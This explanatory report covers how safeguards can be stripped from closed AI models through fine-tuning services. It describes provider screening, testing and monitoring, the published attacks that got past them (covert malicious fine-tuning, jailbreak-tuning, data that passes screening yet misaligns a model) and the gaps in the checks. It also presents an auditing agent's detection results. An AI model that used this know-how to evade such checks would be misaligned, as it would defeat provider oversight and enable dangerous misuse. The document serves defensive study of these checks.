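# Harmful Fine-Tuning Through Closed-Model APIs and the Re-Derivability of Dangerous Variants

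## Re-derivability and fine-tuned variants of closed models

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a smaller set of examples. Some AI companies offer it as an online service, in which a customer uploads examples and the company trains a version of its model on them without handing the model over. Researchers have used such services to remove the safeguards that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Re-derivability is the extent to which someone else could recreate such a version, or get something just as useful, without help from its original makers. A research team that has made a dangerous version of a model must decide who else may have it, and the answer may seem to depend on whether outsiders could get it anyway.

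### A support desk's model

Training determines a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers it uses to compute its answers. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model declines certain requests by itself. They put others around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs.

Suppose a firm that sells coffee machines wants a model that answers customers in the firm's style, and it has 500 old support conversations with good answers. Following OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the firm puts the conversations into a text file, one per line, each with a customer's question and the answer the firm wants. The file needs at least ten lines, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The firm uploads the file, picks a base model (the provider's model from which training starts) and can adjust a few settings. The job finishes minutes or hours later,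 and the firm receives a model name that begins with "ft:". It then uses that name in its requests instead of the base model's name to get answers in the firm's style.

OpenAI uses the uploaded file to update the model's weights, not just as a reference for the model to look up. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), which announces a similar service, describes a step hidden from the customer, in which Amazon makes a separate, private copy of the base model and trains it. The product is a hosted variant, a fine-tuned version that exists only on the provider's servers.

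### What each party holds

If the firm had instead fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain, it would have the new weights on its own disk. It could copy them, send them to a supplier, run them offline or train them further, and nobody could take them back.

A firm that fine-tunes a closed-weight model, which others can use only over the internet, ends up with its data, its settings and a name for the new model, while the provider holds the weights. Under Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model gets exclusive use of the result and can delete it at any time, but cannot download it.

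| | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | User | Customer, who uploads a copy to the provider |
| Settings | User | Customer, in part |
| Weights of the base model | User | Provider |
| Weights of the variant | User | Provider |
| Power to switch the variant off | Nobody, once copies circulate | Provider and customer |

The record that OpenAI returns after a fine-tuning job lists the base model, the random seed and several other settings, but it gives the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) only as a multiplier. OpenAI keeps the underlying rate and the training software. A customer's recipe, the data and settings for training a variant again, therefore works only with a service that the customer does not control.

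This division of property determines what a provider can do when something goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute observes that the deployer of a closed model can add content filters and controls every point of access, whereas people can share and modify open-weight models without oversight. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a provider can likewise detect an attack that removes safeguards through a fine-tuning API (the provider's interface for training a customer's version) and revoke the result, but it can do neither with open weights. In practice, the provider will catch much less than it is in a position to see, and revoking a variant leaves the recipe on the customer's disk.

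### A variant without safeguards

A research team that wants to study what a capable closed model does without its safeguards might fine-tune a variant that answers harmful requests. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the result is not a guide to current models, but it showed that the training fee need not be an obstacle.

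The team must decide who may use the variant, who may have the data and who may have the full recipe. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access decisions into which part of a model to offer, what kind of access to give and which group gets it. This separates choices that the word "release" would combine. Letting an auditor query the variant gives away much less than sharing the training file with them, and posting the file online gives away more still.

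The choice is awkward because the variant and the recipe carry different risks. Sharing the variant means giving people access through the team's own account, which the team or the provider can revoke later. The recipe is text that the team cannot recall after publication, though it has no effect until somebody finds a model to train with it. It is not obvious which is more dangerous to release.

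Research teams have made different decisions about what to release. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to study how narrow training shifts a model's political leanings, and announced that they would release their datasets and evaluation suite. OpenAI holds the weights of their variants. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI described fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, once for biology and chemistry and once for cybersecurity, and said it was not releasing those versions. The two decisions are compatible because a model tuned for weapons-related work calls for more caution than one with skewed politics.

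A team inclined to share a variant will probably be tempted to reason that determined outsiders could make it themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the general idea that a would-be attacker would acquire the knowledge even without publication. No one can weigh this argument without knowing which outsiders could make the variant, when, and at what price.

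### Defining re-derivability

Whether a variant is re-derivable depends on the actor, the date, and a limit on money, effort and risk. It is re-derivable if the actor could start on that date and obtain it within that limit, without help from its makers. The limit covers the training fee, the work of finding or writing data, the trouble of getting an account, and whatever the actor stands to lose if the provider notices.

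There are two kinds. Exact re-derivability is the ability to remake the variant from the same base model. Functional re-derivability is the ability to get an equally useful variant from any model at all. Write *E*(*a*, *t*) for the least that actor *a*, starting at date *t*, would have to pay for an exact remake, and *F*(*a*, *t*) for the least that the same actor would have to pay for a functional equivalent. Then

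*F*(*a*, *t*) ≤ *E*(*a*, *t*)

because remaking the variant from its own base model is one of the ways of getting something equally useful. Where no route exists, the cost is infinite. The inequality has a consequence for policy: a provider that closes its fine-tuning service can make *E* infinite for everyone and leave *F* where it was, if the cheapest route never ran through that service.

The actor matters because ability varies so much. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it independently. For anyone above that zone a withheld variant is re-derivable at tolerable cost, and for anyone inside it the variant may not be. Their account of GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI at first held back in 2019, has a good example. Two master's students at Brown University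 replicated and published a version of it, wanting to demonstrate that a malicious actor would find replication straightforward. What they demonstrated directly was that two people with their training and resources could do it. (Theirs was a functional equivalent; the students had no access to OpenAI's weights.)

The date of a fine-tuning job matters because providers change their services, sometimes without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer with an apparently harmless dataset reported that a job that had passed the company's safety evaluation later failed it with the same data, seed and settings. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. This is only one user's report about a harmless job, but it shows how a complete recipe can work one month and fail another even when the user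 changes nothing.

If a team posts its training file and a stranger uses it to train a copy, the stranger has not re-derived the variant "without its makers' help." Testing re-derivability fairly therefore means assuming that the team publishes nothing and asking what the stranger could still do with what was already public. Without this assumption, almost any variant looks re-derivable, because following a training recipe is usually much easier than finding one.

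An "exact" remake also need not have weights identical to the original's. It has the same base model and the same recipe, and it behaves the same to within the variation that chance in training produces. Chance affects, for instance, the order of the training examples, and a number called the random seed determines that order. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 checkpoints (saved states of models in training) from two base models and two datasets, includes a comparison of harmfulness scores between models that share data and settings and differ only in the seed.

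The literature has no settled definition of "re-derivability". *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which concerns keeping checkable records of the evidence behind AI output, uses "re-derivation" in a strict sense. The recorded input and historical configuration must reproduce the same set of artifacts, with matching identities, versions and digests (short computed fingerprints of a file). If any of the configuration is missing, the claim of re-derivation fails. A customer could never show that a hosted variant met this standard, because they have no weights from which to compute a fingerprint. A comment under *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk*, a LessWrong forum post about ideas that become dangerous when widely known, uses the term much more loosely: "anyone can rederive anything with enough time (maybe)". The commenter argued that the time someone would have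 needed to find a secret alone should determine how long they keep it, so a person who would have found it in a week should keep it for a week. The comment is about ideas, which people can rederive without a provider's permission, but asking how long re-derivation would take, rather than whether it is possible, also works well for models.

### The conditions for exact re-derivation

To remake a hosted variant exactly, an outsider needs all seven of the following to hold.

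1. The provider offers the base model for fine-tuning. Many closed models are never on offer, and offers lapse. OpenAI plans to stop taking new self-serve jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, after which even the published data of Graham and colleagues will not yield their GPT-4.1 variants through that service. A second provider can keep a route open for a while: Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

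2. The provider accepts the outsider's account. Since 7 May 2026 OpenAI has refused new jobs from organisations that had never run one. The same recipe can thus be usable for an established customer and useless to a newcomer.

3. The training data passes the provider's screening. At Microsoft, a job fails if the automatic check finds harmful content above a set level of severity.

4. Training removes the safeguards. An outsider without the team's file has to find data that does this, and a provider may have trained the base model to resist it.

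5. The finished variant passes its own checks. OpenAI assesses each one in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail.

6. The provider does not stop the use. A variant can lose the safeguards in its weights and still run behind the ones around it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that suspicious activity may bring errors, limits on access to models or a blocked account.

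7. The variant stays online for as long as the outsider needs it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base models.

All seven conditions must hold, so confidence in each one separately can be misleading. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all seven holding would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation covers a single attempt. An outsider who can try again has better odds, but at a higher cost and with more exposure to the provider. Some conditions can't be met by trying again, such as the availability of a base model that every service has withdrawn.

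A published demonstration that a team removed a closed model's safeguards is evidence that the first five conditions held for that team at the time, and usually that the sixth held during the tests. It is weaker evidence that the conditions would hold for someone else a year later, particularly if the team reported its findings to the provider.

Most of the listed conditions don't apply to the functional route when it starts from downloadable weights. Someone fine-tuning on their own machine has no provider to screen the data or close the account, and the variant stays online until its owner switches it off. The fourth condition still applies, and the open-weight model must also be good enough at the task to stand in for the closed one. OpenAI faced a similar question about quality with gpt-oss-120b, and found that on most of its evaluations another open-weight model already scored at or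 near the same level.

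## Provider checks on fine-tuning jobs and what published attacks showed

When an outsider tries to remake a hosted variant, the provider checks the training data they upload, tests the finished model, and monitors the model for as long as they use it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each disclose some details of these checks, and customers have reported others on support forums, usually just after a check blocked them. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but its checks still matter here because three of the four attacks described below went through them.

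### Screening the training file

Suppose the coffee-machine firm takes its 500 support conversations to Microsoft. Before training starts, Microsoft automatically checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the file fails, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft tells the firm which categories were flagged and asks it to fix the data and try again. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. It sets the permitted severity level, and customers can't change it, even if they have custom content filters on their other models.

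Microsoft introduced the check in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning. The company gave two reasons in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024). Customers worried that they might accidentally remove a model's safeguards while training it for something else, and Microsoft wanted to stop bad actors from doing so on purpose. The check was still in place in April 2026, when Microsoft described it in a note on the risks of its OpenAI models.

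OpenAI's guide explains how to upload a file and start a fine-tuning job but doesn't mention screening for harmful content. Customers discover the screening when a job fails. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer quotes the full message. OpenAI had blocked the file because it either contained too many examples that violated the usage policies or attempted to create model outputs that violated them. The customer did not learn which reason applied or which lines were at fault. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples and counts them across the whole file, but the message gives no number.

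Google says the least about its checks. Google Cloud's overview of supervised fine-tuning covers file sizes, supported models, regions and prices, but doesn't mention screening for harmful content. Google can drop individual examples from a customer's file and report a reason for each, but the reference entry for that report names no safety reason. Google may well screen files without saying so, since disclosure could make evasion easier. OpenAI's screening is publicly known only because its customers complained about it.

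### Testing the finished variant

A customer's log in a 2026 forum thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, shows the order of events at OpenAI. The training file passed validation within a second, so that step may cover little more than the file's format. Training began a second later. About 45 minutes after that, OpenAI created the new model and started evaluating it against the usage policies. So the variant already exists when OpenAI tests it, and the result determines whether the customer may use it.

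OpenAI tests a variant in 13 categories, including hate, threats, sexual content, instructions for self-harm, propaganda, sensitive data and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass mark, which the guide does not give. A customer whose variant fails learns which categories it failed and can request more detail through the API. OpenAI suggests using this information to decide what to change before training again.

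Microsoft tests the variant in a simulated conversation, the same method it uses for its base models. The test covers the same four kinds of harm as the data screening. If the share of harmful answers exceeds Microsoft's limit, the customer can't deploy the variant, is again not charged, and receives a message naming the categories of harm. Microsoft states in its privacy terms that it logs only whether the variant is deployable, so an investigator looking into a misused variant couldn't tell from the log whether it had passed easily or narrowly.

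Neither company's list has a separate category for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the uses of a capable model without safeguards that worry people most. OpenAI would presumably put such requests under advice on illegal acts, a category it illustrates with a phrase about shoplifting. Testing with sample questions also reveals only the behavior those questions elicit, and neither company publishes its questions or says how many it asks.

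Google's customers can also run an evaluation, but it is optional and serves a different purpose. The worked example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* scores the variant's answers for fluency. The customer chooses the measure and pays for the evaluation. Google's overview mentions no safety test that a variant must pass before release.

### Monitoring and action against accounts

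Once a variant is running, the provider can see what people ask it and what it answers. The table below shows what OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud tell customers about how they use this information. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Requests, sorted by level of risk | Prompts and answers, and patterns in them over time | Activity that automatic classifiers find suspicious |
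| What counts against the customer | Reaching a high level repeatedly | Frequency, severity and signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts | A suspected breach of the usage policies |
| Who reviews | Not stated | An AI model by default, staff in unclear cases | Staff may read flagged prompts |
| What the customer hears | An error and a warning email | An email, usually with a chance to explain | Staff may ask for clarification |
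| Final step | Loss of access if the requests go on, usually after seven days | Suspension or termination | Suspension or termination |

It is less clear how far these procedures protect against a dangerous variant, since the companies wrote most of them with ordinary models in mind. OpenAI's procedure applies to GPT-5 and later models, but its guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family for fine-tuning. OpenAI made an earlier, vaguer commitment about fine-tuned models when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning. It said that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on customers' variants and monitored how customers used them. If it still runs these evaluations, a variant that passed its first test could fail a later one.

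Microsoft is more explicit. Its filters check prompts and answers in real time for base models and fine-tuned ones alike.

Google's abuse monitoring covers its generative AI services generally, without singling out tuned models. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers can't turn off the filters for child sexual abuse material and certain personal information. They can adjust the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. If tuned versions follow the same defaults, a Gemini variant trained to answer dangerous questions would run without the dangerous content filter, and Google would have to rely on abuse monitoring to detect it.

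All three companies also treat some customers differently. Microsoft lets approved customers with highly confidential data opt out of human review, and acknowledges that its detection may then be less accurate. By default, Google does not log prompts for customers who have signed a master agreement with it, and other customers can apply for the same exemption. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted service. There are good reasons for these arrangements, such as a hospital's duty to keep patient records from a cloud company's staff. But they also make the chance of detection depend on who the outsider is, so an employee of a large, trusted organisation might use a dangerous variant under much lighter monitoring than a stranger with a week-old account.

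Google goes further with the models it designates "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. It logs every prompt and response for these models for up to 30 days, and customers may be unable to opt out. Monitoring on that scale is therefore practical when a provider thinks a model warrants it.

Blocking an account also has a limit, because the blocked person can open a new one. When a developer's application serves many users, OpenAI can block an individual user, but it asks the developer to make sure that person does not return under a new account.

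### The cost to honest customers

Before uploading the file, the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* ran every entry through OpenAI's public moderation tool, a free service that scores text for harmful content. The tool flagged nothing, even at a very sensitive setting. OpenAI still rejected the file for GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and all the GPT-4o models, although the customer had already used the same data to train GPT-3.5. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer described much the same experience and asked whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard to training files than its public tool does. Another user replied that the check seemed overly strict, but nobody from OpenAI answered the question in the thread.

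A stricter standard would make sense because the public tool was not built to predict what a model will learn from a file, and it makes mistakes even when detecting harmful text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the tool's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure combines the share of harmful texts a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect tool scores 1. The scores range from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.747 for advice on illegal acts. OpenAI measured them on data available in September 2024.

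The public tool and the test of finished variants also cover different categories. Each has 13, but they share only nine. Propaganda, policy-violating advice and two kinds of sensitive data appear only in the test of variants. If the screening of training files uses similar categories, which OpenAI has not confirmed, a file could pass the public tool and still be full of material that OpenAI rejects. That might explain why a customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* had to cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, removing several lines by hand because they mentioned politics. The shortened file was far smaller than OpenAI recommends.

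Some customers need harmful text for a harmless purpose. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum for help with a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. Her organisation's data had failed the check for violence, with a count of 70 in the error message, but the classifier needed those examples. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify its content filters, and she asked whether that approval could extend to training. Nobody replied in the thread, but Microsoft's documentation implies that it could not, because customers can't modify the checks on fine-tuning jobs.

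Provider checks can also change or break. Besides the customer whose variant passed OpenAI's safety evaluation and later failed it with identical data and settings, a second customer complained in *Fine-tuning blocked* of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. In the 2026 log, the evaluation stopped with an internal error three times in a row. The customer saw this on three jobs with two base models, and others had reported the same fault in February with several kinds of harmless data. The customer asked whether a variant was usable when the evaluation had broken down rather than found a problem, which OpenAI's guide does not cover.

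These accounts come from customers with a reason to complain. Nobody else can inspect the rejected files, and a customer who calls a dataset clean may be wrong. The threads show that such cases happen, but not how often, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives a false positive rate (the share of harmless files that a check wrongly flags) in its description of the checks. Still, the complaints help explain why a provider can't simply tighten the screening until nothing harmful gets through. It would lose customers like Ayala, and its checks already turn some of them away.

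### The published attacks

Researchers have repeatedly produced variants without safeguards despite the checks of their day.

In 2023, a team that included researchers from Stanford and Princeton carried out the $0.20 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also overrode many of the safeguards of Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Both models then answered a wide range of harmful requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that fine-tuning removed a general restraint rather than teaching the models anything new.

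In 2024 Halawi, Wei and colleagues reported in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that their fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99 per cent of the time. The attack avoided detection at all three points where providers check: dataset inspection, safety evaluations, and classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs.

In 2025, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that after fine-tuning, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude 3 Haiku, fully complied with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes.

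In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a stress test of data screening. On the researchers' instructions, Anthropic's model Claude produced training data that passed the screening but still made a small research model misaligned, meaning the small model behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Claude needed repeated attempts.

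This list is incomplete. By October 2025, Egler, Schulman and Carlini had tested a method that examines the whole fine-tuning job, not only the data, on eight strong attacks in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*.

The first three results show that skilled teams could obtain variants of these models without the providers' consent, through services open to paying customers at the time. The results cover three companies and more than one generation of models, so one careless provider can't explain them. Anyone who argues that a closed model's safeguards are secure because the provider controls the weights has to explain why that control failed in these cases.

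The 2026 result differs because Anthropic's researchers tested a screen on a small model of their own, where they faced no risk of losing an account and no monitoring by an abuse team. They also aimed to change the model's behaviour more broadly than getting it to answer forbidden questions. Their work is good evidence that a file can pass a data screen and still be harmful, but much weaker evidence about what an outsider could do to a commercial model through a commercial service.

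### Attempts, skill and date

The 99 per cent figure for GPT-4 is the share of harmful instructions that the finished variant followed. The share of fine-tuning jobs that got past the provider could be much lower, because a team may fail several times before the job it reports. Teams whose attacks never work also have little to publish, so the literature would contain mostly successes even if most attempts failed.

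An outsider's prospects depend heavily on that missing number. Suppose each job has a chance *p* of producing a working variant, independently of the others, and the provider closes the account after *k* failed jobs. The outsider's chance of success is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 10 per cent, an outsider who can make three attempts has a 27 per cent chance of at least one success, and one who can make 20 has an 88 per cent chance. The values of *p* and *k* are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, because people learn from failure and providers may watch an account more closely after each one. The example still shows why a low success rate per job would offer little protection if failed jobs carried no penalty. In their descriptions of these checks, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft states a number of rejected jobs that would trigger an account review, and Microsoft does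 not charge for failed jobs.

The second gap is skill. All four results came from professional AI researchers who knew the earlier literature and could tell a working variant from one that merely sounded compliant. None of the results measures how someone without that background would do. In the 2026 stress test, an AI system did the work that a human expert would otherwise have done, but it did so at the request of its own developer, and a model offered to the public might refuse the same request. The test was not designed to measure how much help an unskilled person could get from such a model.

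In a fairly simple experiment, a provider could recruit people with no fine-tuning experience, give each an ordinary account, a fixed budget and a few weeks, and count how many obtained a working variant before its systems stopped them. It would have to repeat the experiment whenever its checks changed. Only providers know how many suspicious jobs they reject, variants they block and accounts they close. If providers published those counts, outsiders would learn more from them than from another successful attack.

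It is also unknown how the same attacks would fare against today's checks. The 2023 result came before Microsoft announced its screening. Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern moderation systems blocked some earlier attacks, and that others had only partly removed the safeguards or had made the model's answers worse. Someone who followed a 2023 recipe in 2025 might well have failed. A skilled team still succeeded with a newer method, but the forum threads suggest that OpenAI kept changing its checks afterwards.

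Even a successful attack today would leave the sixth condition partly open, because criminals would use a variant for longer than researchers do. Researchers can show that a variant answers harmful requests by asking it one set of test questions. Someone who wanted a biology assistant or a hacking tool would use the variant for weeks, and each session would give the provider another chance to detect the misuse. OpenAI's warning period of about a week, if it applied to variants at all, could end that prolonged use but would hardly interfere with a short research test.

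## Auditing a whole fine-tuning job

OpenAI and Microsoft describe screening the training file and testing the finished variant as separate steps. A whole-job audit examines the dataset, the base model and the variant together. Several published attacks got past the separate checks, so it matters how much a combined audit would catch.

### What separate checks miss

A data filter typically scores each training example separately for harmful content. This works when the harm lies in individual examples. But training adjusts the model to the whole file, including patterns that run across hundreds of examples and that no single example reveals. A model can therefore learn something harmful from a file even if a careful reader would approve every line. A stricter filter doesn't solve this, because the individual lines may contain nothing harmful.

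Egler and colleagues ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one of the others, the lines it flagged had no part in the attack. The tool also flagged 10.75 per cent of HelpSteer, a public dataset about helpful answers that the team used as a harmless comparison. A provider that rejected files based only on the number of flags would have rejected HelpSteer before most of the attack datasets.

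A filter could instead judge an example by its effect on the model. *DataShield* (2026) describes one that measures how far an example shifts the base model's internal states (the numbers it computes while processing a text) in the direction associated with complying with requests. In the experiments, training on examples with a large shift weakened the model's safeguards, and leaving those examples out kept them in place. The method is meant for ordinary data that weakens safeguards by accident. It still scores examples one at a time, so an attack spread over a whole file might escape it too.

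Safety tests of the finished variant have a similar gap. An attacker needs the variant to help only when asked in a particular way that the attacker already knows. Egler and colleagues tested attack variants with a public set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Many of the variants looked fairly safe when asked plainly, but they gave harmful answers far more often when the researchers adapted the requests to each attack.

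The main reason to combine the checks is that the training data usually contains clues about which questions to ask the variant. An examiner who has read the file can form a hypothesis about what it teaches, test it on the variant, and ask the base model the same question to see whether fine-tuning changed the answer.

### The auditing agent

Reading thousands of files this way would take a large staff, so Egler and colleagues used an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide its next step. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no extra training. The larger Claude Opus 4 was unsuitable because its safeguards made it refuse parts of the work.

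The agent had up to six tools. It could

- read individual training examples;
- get a summary of the whole file, which other models prepared in chunks so that no line went unread;
- question the base model and the variant side by side;
- run the 330 harmful requests as a fixed test;
- run an adapted version of that test, changed to fit what it suspected;
- write and run short programs.

It chose the order itself and finished by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons.

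The team tested it on 13 variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks, and the team confirmed that each attack worked before including it. The eight included two versions of covert malicious fine-tuning, a class of attack that hides the harmful purpose of the data from screening. Another was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker knows. The other five variants came from harmless jobs: general instructions, helpful answers, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and examples of insecure code for teaching. The team wanted some of these to be difficult cases, since ordinary training can weaken safeguards too.

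For each set of tools, the agent audited every variant 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The team counted every score at or above a chosen threshold as an alarm. The table shows what share of the audits of malicious jobs raised an alarm when the threshold allowed a given false positive rate. The last column gives AUROC, the chance that a random audit of a malicious job scores higher than a random audit of a harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

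| Tools | Caught, no false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, fixed test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
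| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, with programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An agent that could only talk to the two models did little better than guessing. The most helpful single tool was access to the training data. The best support for auditing the whole job comes from letting the agent adapt its test to what it had seen in that data. With the data, the questions and a fixed test, the agent caught 1.9 per cent of the malicious jobs it audited without a false alarm. With an adapted test, it caught 45.3 per cent.

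### How firm the 56.2 per cent is

The best detection rate in the study is 56.2 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate. That threshold flags 90 of the 160 malicious audits and one of the 100 harmless ones. Raising it enough to clear the harmless audit leaves only 10 of the 160 malicious audits flagged, or 6.2 per cent.

The neighbouring rows also look unstable. Adding summaries to the data, questions and adapted test cut detection at 1 per cent from 47.7 to 4.2 per cent, and then adding programs raised it to 56.2. The last two set-ups have the same AUROC, so it is very unlikely that writing programs made the agent 13 times better at telling the jobs apart. More likely, one or two harmless audits with very high scores set the threshold. The column for 5 per cent is steadier. The best four set-ups there caught between 57 and 61 per cent, and the one with summaries but no test caught 51.

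The 100 harmless audits covered only five jobs, each audited 20 times. Even if they had covered 100 unrelated jobs, one false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5 per cent, and no false alarms with a rate of up to about 3 per cent. A provider's customers submit far more varied jobs than these five, and the agent might misjudge an unfamiliar kind of dataset every time.

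Some of the false alarms also had a basis. The variant trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were of little use. The agent gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. A capable agent can also get a harmful answer out of a variant trained on harmless data, much as a determined user can with an ordinary model, and this will happen more often the more freely the agent can experiment. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their problem setup. It is not obvious how a provider should treat a customer whose harmless data weakened the safeguards.

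Running more audits of the same job improved detection. In one version, a second agent received the results of ten audits, could read their full records and investigate further, and then gave the final score. When the agents had only the data and the questions, this method caught 49.4 per cent without a false alarm, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit with the same tools. A single agent can fixate on a few odd examples, and the second agent could check one audit's findings against the other nine.

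The result also depends on the model behind the agent. With the data and the questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate, against 20.3 per cent for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, gave the harmless jobs suitably low scores but was poor at eliciting revealing behaviour from the attack variants. All three models are now old, and a current one would probably catch more of these eight attacks. It's unclear how it would do against attacks designed with such an agent in mind. The team's own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they thought a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

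### Ten malicious jobs among 10,000

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and audits each one with the best set-up. It catches 56.2 per cent of the 10, or about 6, and misses about 4. It also raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless jobs, or about 100, so only about one alarm in 19 is real.

In general, if a share *m* of jobs is malicious, the audit catches a share *d* of those, and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

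*md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

If *m*, the share of jobs that are malicious, is 0.1 per cent, this comes to 5.3 per cent. If *m* is 1 per cent, it comes to 36 per cent. Both values of *m* are invented, and providers have not given the real one in their descriptions of the checks. The rarer attacks are, the more a provider should care about false alarms relative to detection.

Whether 100 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the provider does after an alarm. Blocking every flagged job automatically would turn away 100 honest customers to stop 6 attackers. Sending flagged jobs to staff would mean reviewing about 106 jobs instead of 10,000, which seems manageable, though a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 100 of them may stop looking carefully.

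The audits are cheap. An audit with the data and the questions took several minutes and cost about $1, while the team paid OpenAI $120 on average to train a variant. Adding tools raises the cost, and the version with ten audits would presumably cost more than $10, but price is still a weak reason not to audit.

The set-up that caught 45.3 per cent with no false alarms in the test would catch 4 or 5 of the 10 malicious jobs, but it could still raise about 300 false alarms among 10,000 jobs, because the test cannot rule out a false positive rate of 3 per cent. A provider would need to run the agent on many more harmless jobs before relying on such a strict threshold.

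### Three attempts by one outsider

Now suppose that an outsider trying to remake a variant submits three malicious jobs, and that each has a 56.2 per cent chance of detection regardless of what happened to the others. The chance that the provider catches all three is 0.562³, or about 18 per cent. The chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82 per cent

If the provider ended the outsider's access at the first detection, an outsider caught on the first job could not submit a second. The chance of success would stay at 1 − 0.562, or 44 per cent, however many attempts the outsider had planned. The penalty for a detected job therefore matters about as much as the detector. The 44 per cent figure assumes that the provider recognises the same person behind a new account, which is hard.

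Given the false alarms in the previous example, a provider that ended a customer's access after every alarm would expel about 18 honest customers for each attacker. It could reasonably reserve that penalty for cases a person had confirmed, but some attackers would then get another try while awaiting review.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because 56.2 per cent is an average over eight attacks that the agent caught at very different rates. The agent caught every attack at least some of the time. Backdoored data received some of the highest average scores, possibly because Sonnet 4 had learned about that kind of attack from its own training data. The agent did worst on an attack whose training data gives no visible hint of its purpose, and it found one of the two versions of covert malicious fine-tuning harder than the other.

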